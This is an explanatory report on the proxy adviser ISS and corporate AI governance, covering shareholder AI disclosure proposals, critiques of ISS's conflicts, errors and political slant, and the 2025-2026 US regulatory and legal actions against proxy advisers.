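In three cases in 2024, companies made commitments on AI disclosure directly to shareholders. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of labour unions, withdrew proposals at Comcast and Disney after both agreed to disclose more about their use of AI. Disney had first tried to exclude the proposal it received, but the SEC's staff refused. The health insurer UnitedHealth promised the Shareholder Association for Research and Education a report on its ethical guidelines, governance and complaint procedures for AI. Two months after the association announced that it had withdrawn its proposal, UnitedHealth's sustainability report included a section on responsible AI.

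These are the clearest examples of shareholder pressure changing AI disclosure, because the company got something specific in return. The pressure came from the filers, and no vote took place. ISS may still have influenced the outcome indirectly, since a board that expected ISS to support a proposal would have expected a higher vote and so had more reason to settle. Cavé and colleagues think it plausible that the three companies anticipated shareholders' demands, given the support for similar proposals elsewhere, but they don't attribute the settlements to ISS.

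More direct evidence might resemble a 2026 dispute at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, though it had nothing to do with AI. Two investors withdrew proposals on emissions and deforestation after ISS recommended voting for them, and Westcott thinks the company had probably reached agreements with the investors. But the company was also under pressure from the investors themselves. One had threatened to campaign against the board, and the other had won a court order that put its proposal on the ballot.

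### Other reasons to adopt AI governance

Greater use of AI would have given companies reason to act without ISS. Rizak and Lomax found some form of AI oversight or expertise at 51% of information technology companies in the S&P 500, compared with 31% overall. ISS Governance itself concludes that companies are responding to their exposure to AI rather than to a general norm. It points out that five sectors account for nearly 75% of the companies with board oversight, but those sectors also contain a large share of all US public companies, so rates within each sector are more informative.

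Regulation was growing over the same period. Hong notes in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* that the EU's AI Act can apply to American companies whose AI affects people in the EU, and that US states have passed many AI laws of their own. Companies need someone to oversee compliance with these rules, regardless of ISS's views. Lawsuits also give boards a reason to focus on AI. Meta, for example, faces copyright claims over the material it used to train AI, and its 10-K describes both the litigation and its AI risks.

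Investors have also made their own demands. By February 2024, members of a coalition that campaigns for ethical AI had more than $8.5 trillion in assets. In Glass Lewis's 2024 policy survey, 65% of US investors wanted every company to disclose how its board oversees AI. Glass Lewis then adopted its own policy on AI oversight for 2025, so even pressure from proxy advisers may not have come mainly from ISS. In December 2025, an SEC advisory committee recommended that companies disclose their boards' oversight of AI.

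All these pressures grew at about the same time, and they were probably strongest at large companies that use a lot of AI. The adoption surveys count disclosures but don't separate their causes. Comparing companies that received AI proposals with those that didn't would not separate them either, because shareholders choose their targets. Meta has given a board committee responsibility for AI and still receives several AI proposals a year. Lockheed Martin received none in 2025, which Wenger suggests may be because its disclosures and contact with investors had already addressed their concerns. Comparing only these two companies could make it look as if proposals lead to worse disclosure.

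### Why the evidence is stronger for executive pay

Research on pay provides better evidence that companies change their behaviour to satisfy proxy advisers. *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (2015), by Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, found that around the introduction of say-on-pay in the United States, many companies changed their pay programmes before the vote in ways that proxy advisers were known to favour, apparently to avoid an adverse recommendation. Share prices tended to react negatively, which suggests that investors didn't think the changes made the companies more valuable.

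Some of those companies may have been responding to large shareholders who wanted the same changes. But the case that the advisers influenced them is still fairly strong, because companies knew which features the advisers disliked and when the vote would take place. They also had good reason to avoid an adverse recommendation, which could push support for a typical plan below the level at which ISS expected boards to respond.

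Boards have much less reason to change their AI governance to satisfy ISS. Most companies never face an AI proposal, and nearly all the proposals voted on in 2025 and 2026 were at technology companies or businesses close to the sector. A company without a committee for AI may do worse on a QualityScore question, but ISS has no voting rule requiring it to oppose the directors for that reason alone.

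## What do companies and the US Chamber of Commerce object to, and how does ISS answer?

Companies complained about ISS long before it advised anyone on AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019), the country's largest business lobby, accused ISS and Glass Lewis of making errors, being "rife with conflicts of interest" and explaining too little about how they reach their recommendations. Other critics say that ISS leans left and that it has great power over companies without owning their shares. ISS replies that its clients choose the voting policy and decide how to vote, and that it gains nothing from the result.

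Much of the Chamber's evidence comes from an annual survey of companies that it ran with the stock exchange operator Nasdaq. Because ISS judges the companies that respond, the survey is useful for learning what they resent but unreliable on how often ISS is wrong.

### Conflicts of interest

ISS-Corporate sells governance advice, including on board oversight of AI, to the same companies that ISS rates. A company might buy that advice hoping for better treatment, or fearing worse treatment if it doesn't. ISS also stands to gain when its standards are hard to meet without help. For example, a board that scores badly on the new AI questions in the Governance QualityScore might well turn to ISS-Corporate for advice.

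In the 2019 survey, 19% of respondents identified significant conflicts of interest at proxy advisers, up from 10% a year earlier, according to Compliance Week's *More companies pointing finger at proxy advisory firms* (2019).

ISS describes its safeguards in its *Best Practice Principles for Providers of Shareholder Voting Research and Analysis* (2024). ISS-Corporate is a separate legal entity with its own premises and management. Staff at the two companies may not discuss who ISS-Corporate's clients are, and ISS does not tie its employees' pay to ISS-Corporate's sales. ISS-Corporate tells companies that buying its services will not earn them favourable recommendations. Investors can look up which companies pay ISS-Corporate, for what and how much, but ISS's researchers cannot.

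These rules make it harder for an analyst to favour a paying company, but the group still has an interest in selling advice on standards that it sets. The rules apply mainly to voting research. The QualityScore comes from the group's sustainability arm, where ISS follows separate codes of conduct.

Outsiders can't easily test whether the separation works, because ISS does not publish its list of corporate clients. *Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) describes an indirect test by Li, who found that ISS became more critical of a company's management after Glass Lewis, which then had no consulting business, began covering that company. This suggests that ISS had been too lenient when it faced no competition.

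#### A language model as a benchmark

Lee and Souther also gave Meta's language model Llama the text of each shareholder proposal, the filer's supporting statement and the board's reply, and asked it to recommend a vote for or against. Its recommendations matched ISS's on 71.7% of proposals. When they added ISS's published guideline for that type of proposal, the share rose to 75%.

In some cases, the model's output, based on ISS's guidelines, favoured a proposal that ISS opposed. ISS's advice then suited management, because boards almost always oppose shareholder proposals. Such cases were more likely at companies that disclosed hiring an outside governance consultant.

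This fits the suspicion that companies can influence ISS's advice, but Lee and Souther stress that it doesn't prove this. Companies rarely name their consultants, so the study can't show that any of them were ISS-Corporate. A company that fears losing a vote may hire a consultant and also argue its case to ISS more forcefully, and ISS may find that case convincing. The model also applies the guidelines imperfectly. Tossing a coin would match ISS about half the time, and the guidelines added only 3.3 points of agreement. Some of the remaining disagreement must reflect the model's mistakes or facts available to ISS's analysts but not to the model.

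If the suspicion is right, the bias helps the kind of company the Chamber represents, so shareholders who file proposals would have more reason to complain than the Chamber does.

### Errors and short response times

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported that only 39% of companies in the 2019 survey believed proxy advisers research issues carefully. The American Council for Capital Formation's *New Report Highlights Impact & Extent of Flawed Proxy Advisor Recommendations* announced a paper the council had commissioned, which argues that advisers' reports often contain factual or analytical flaws and leave companies little time to respond.

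The council also surveyed companies, and nearly 37% said they had no opportunity to respond to an adverse recommendation from ISS, according to the Washington Examiner's *Influential advisers blindsiding corporate America on shareholder votes*. In the 2017 season, 19.3% of the total vote came in during the three days after an adverse ISS recommendation, up from 15.3% in 2016. A company that needs four days to rebut a mistake would therefore reach some investors after they had voted.

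The 19.3% figure overstates the problem, however. Some of those investors would have voted in those three days anyway, and investors can generally change their votes until the deadline. A comparison with the days after favourable recommendations would better show how many votes the advice prompts.

ISS reports that in 2024 it delivered its benchmark reports on US meetings an average of 21.7 days before the meeting, up from 19.1 days in 2023. That usually leaves time for a public reply, although some reports presumably arrive much later. ISS also has a portal where companies can verify data, and procedures for handling factual errors and complaints.

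Companies can use the data-checking portal to correct errors of fact, such as when an analyst overlooks a sentence in the proxy statement that puts the audit committee in charge of AI. But the portal can't settle a disagreement over judgement if the analyst has read that sentence and still thinks the company discloses too little.

Companies wanted to see draft recommendations before investors did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) reported that companies welcomed the chance to "review and comment" on drafts under a new SEC process and did not expect it to cause delays. Nasdaq told the SEC in a comment letter that 81% of the surveyed companies knew about the rulemaking and 99% of those supported it, or about 80% of all respondents. The SEC dropped the rule's main requirements in 2022, and in 2025 a federal appeals court held that the agency could not regulate paid voting advice as proxy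 solicitation.

### The same rules for unlike companies

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says ISS and Glass Lewis are in effect the "standard setters" for American corporate governance and argues that small and mid-size companies have little power against them. A policy suited to a global bank may be a poor fit for a manufacturer with 300 employees, which can't easily spare directors for another committee.

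The best evidence that advisers make companies more alike comes from executive pay. *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?* (Matsusaka and Shu, 2022) cites research by Cabezon which found that advisers' recommendations led companies to standardise pay contracts excessively.

ISS answers the claim that every client gets the same advice by saying that it applies many policies. In 2024 it administered more than 400 custom policies, which covered about 90% of the shares it voted for clients, and it also offered seven specialty policies. This is a strong reply, though it is weaker if many of the custom policies are lightly edited copies of the benchmark, as some of Glass Lewis's were.

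The benchmark has also become less rigid. Lee and Souther found that nearly 45% of ISS's guidelines on shareholder proposals called for case-by-case decisions in 2021, compared with less than 15% in earlier years of their sample, which began in 2009. But boards probably find case-by-case advice harder to predict, since the language model's output matched ISS's advice least often under those guidelines. ISS can't fully satisfy companies that want both individual treatment and clear rules.

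#### Companies' reluctance on AI

The same disagreement appears in ISS's 2025 policy survey, which asked whether companies that use AI heavily should assess its risks under a global framework. Dunshee (2025), in *ISS Policy Survey Results*, gives the answers of investors and non-investors, a group that includes companies:

| View | Investors | Non-investors |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a global AI risk framework is timely for most companies that use AI heavily | 58% | 16% |
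| It is premature for most of them | 41% | 84% |
| Companies should disclose board oversight of AI in all or most cases | 43% | 13% |
| They should do so only where AI plays a significant role | 54% | 73% |
| Disclosure alone does not necessarily show that a board understands AI | 69% | 53% |
| Outside advisers are enough for most boards, unless AI is central or poses significant risks | 38% | 58% |

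The survey drew few responses, so the 84% represents at most about 70 respondents and the 58% at most about 96. People who answer a policy survey may also have stronger views than those who don't.

The two groups agree more about disclosure than about the framework. Most respondents in each group would limit disclosure of AI oversight to companies where AI matters most, and most also doubt that disclosure proves understanding. That doubt also applies to the QualityScore, because a board could earn credit for describing its oversight of AI without overseeing it well.

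The closest thing here to an industry objection about ISS and AI is non-investors' resistance to a framework, but they were resisting a policy ISS had only asked about, not advice it had given. The Chamber's 2019 and 2020 surveys came before the recent wave of AI proposals, and the main government complaints are about climate, diversity and competition. Boards that oppose an AI proposal backed by ISS disagree with its advice, but their published arguments usually address the proposal rather than ISS.

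### Political slant

Republican officials accuse ISS of promoting environmental and social causes at investors' expense. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from Matsusaka and Shu, who studied more than 6 million votes by 155 mutual fund families between 2004 and 2017. They asked whether ISS's advice led funds to vote as they would have after their own research.

The researchers counted a fund family as informed about a company if it had downloaded the company's proxy statement from the SEC's website before the meeting. They then compared the effect of being informed with that of having an adviser. Suppose 50% of funds with neither research nor advice support a type of proposal, compared with 40% of informed funds and 60% of ISS's customers. Research has then lowered support by 10 points, while ISS's advice has raised it by 10.

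Matsusaka and Shu found that Glass Lewis's advice generally moved votes in the same direction as research did, but that ISS's advice moved them in the opposite direction more often than not.

Matsusaka and Shu propose a commercial explanation. Since most funds gain little from voting well, they buy ISS's service for its voting system and for protection against claims that they neglected their duties. Socially responsible funds care much more about the advice, because ISS's recommendations also affect how its other customers vote. ISS could therefore please these funds by leaning their way, with little risk of losing the rest. As evidence, Matsusaka and Shu show that ISS's recommendations tended to move votes in the direction socially responsible funds preferred.

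They call the evidence for this explanation suggestive. Downloading a proxy statement is a rough measure of research, since a fund can read the same document on the company's website. Funds also weren't randomly assigned to do research or rely on advice, though the pattern held after several checks for differences between them. Even if the explanation is correct, ISS would be responding to customers, not necessarily pursuing politics of its own.

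ISS says it bases its recommendations on policies that clients choose, and it offers a specialty policy for socially responsible investors. But Matsusaka and Shu suggest that some funds want to influence other investors' votes, and a separate policy wouldn't satisfy those funds.

The study ends in 2017, well before ISS's recent retreat from environmental and social proposals. Paul Weiss' *ISS Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* notes that the retreat came amid continued regulatory pressure. ISS's record on AI also doesn't fit a simple left-wing slant, since it has backed a conservative group's proposals and opposed some from the left.

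### Influence without a stake

Unlike investors who vote for a bad policy, ISS does not risk losing money when the share price falls. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins raised this objection on December 3, 2026, saying that a few advisers had gained outsized influence over companies despite owning no shares, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

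ISS presents the same fact as a strength, calling itself a disinterested provider with "no stake in the outcome of a particular vote" and no preference about whether clients follow its advice. As a registered investment adviser, it has a legal duty to act in the interest of its clients, but not of the companies it assesses.

ISS could still lose customers by giving bad advice, but that threat is weak if, as Matsusaka and Shu argue, many customers care little about the quality of the advice. They also write that most, but not all, studies find that proxy advice reduces companies' value. Those studies mainly concern pay and traditional governance, so they are weak evidence of whether ISS's views on AI are good for shareholders.

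### Lawsuits, investigations and new rules

Government action against proxy advisers has accelerated since late 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly opened an investigation into ISS and Glass Lewis that November, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026). On December 11, President Trump issued an executive order telling the SEC, the FTC, and the Justice and Labor Departments to examine the industry. The order's title calls the advisers foreign-owned and politically motivated. ISS's majority owner is German, but ISS says it operates at arm's length from its owners, which have adopted policies against interfering in its research.

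Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have sued ISS, alleging that it promoted sustainability ahead of returns. As of August 2026, no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

Some states have also passed laws requiring advisers to give financial justifications for advice that involves sustainability. ISS and Glass Lewis have fought such laws, and Morrison Foerster notes that federal courts have blocked enforcement against them in some cases. Kansas went further and put special requirements on recommendations that go against management. Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination* reports that a federal judge stopped that law from taking effect in June 2026. Under such a law, an adviser would face extra requirements for backing a request for an AI report that the board opposed, but not for siding with the board.

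#### The Justice Department's 1987 letter

On August 5, 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter telling ISS that the department had "no current intention" of challenging the firm's creation under antitrust law. The department had understood that ISS would advise on voting and governance but not on companies' operations or business activities. It now says ISS's corporate consulting contradicts that understanding. It also objects that ISS and Glass Lewis together control more than 90% of the industry.

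The withdrawal lends official support to the objections about consulting and market power, but Morrison Foerster stresses that it is neither an enforcement action nor a finding that ISS broke the law. The department also accepted that investors may follow an adviser's voting recommendation without raising competition concerns.

#### The dispute over clients' votes

The SEC began investigating in March 2026 whether ISS complies with securities law, including its duty to clients. In September it asked a federal court to make ISS hand over four years of records that identify clients and show how they voted. The SEC argues that it is entitled to examine whether a political aim drives ISS's advice at clients' expense (Mijares Torres, 2026, *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe*). ISS replied that the demand raises First Amendment concerns and would expose its clients to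 retaliation for their votes.

On September 18, ISS filed a challenge in Pennsylvania to the SEC's subpoena for client voting information. In *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026), ISS STOXX objects to handing over "millions of lines of data". At a hearing in late October, the judge appeared reluctant to block the subpoena, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*, and does not appear to have ruled by early December. The records could help the SEC establish how closely clients follow ISS, but clients who fear exposure may become more cautious about opposing management.

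#### Permission not to vote

On December 2, 2026, the SEC issued guidance that could reduce demand for voting advice. Under the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, a firm managing an index fund or another passive strategy can agree with its client not to vote, to abstain, or to vote only on certain matters. The SEC also reminds firms to review how any proxy adviser they hire handles conflicts of interest. The guidance also approves mirror voting, in which a fund copies the split among other shareholders, and pass-through voting, in which the fund's investors decide (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*).

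The effect on ISS depends on which funds stop voting. Suppose investors who follow ISS cast 10 of every 100 votes and index funds with their own voting staff cast 25. If those index funds stopped voting, ISS's followers would cast 10 of the remaining 75 votes, or 13%. Mirror voting, in which the index funds copy the split among the other 75 votes, would have the same effect. Support for AI proposals would probably rise too, since the largest index managers have rarely backed them. But if smaller funds that now follow ISS automatically stopped voting, ISS would lose some of its most dependable followers.
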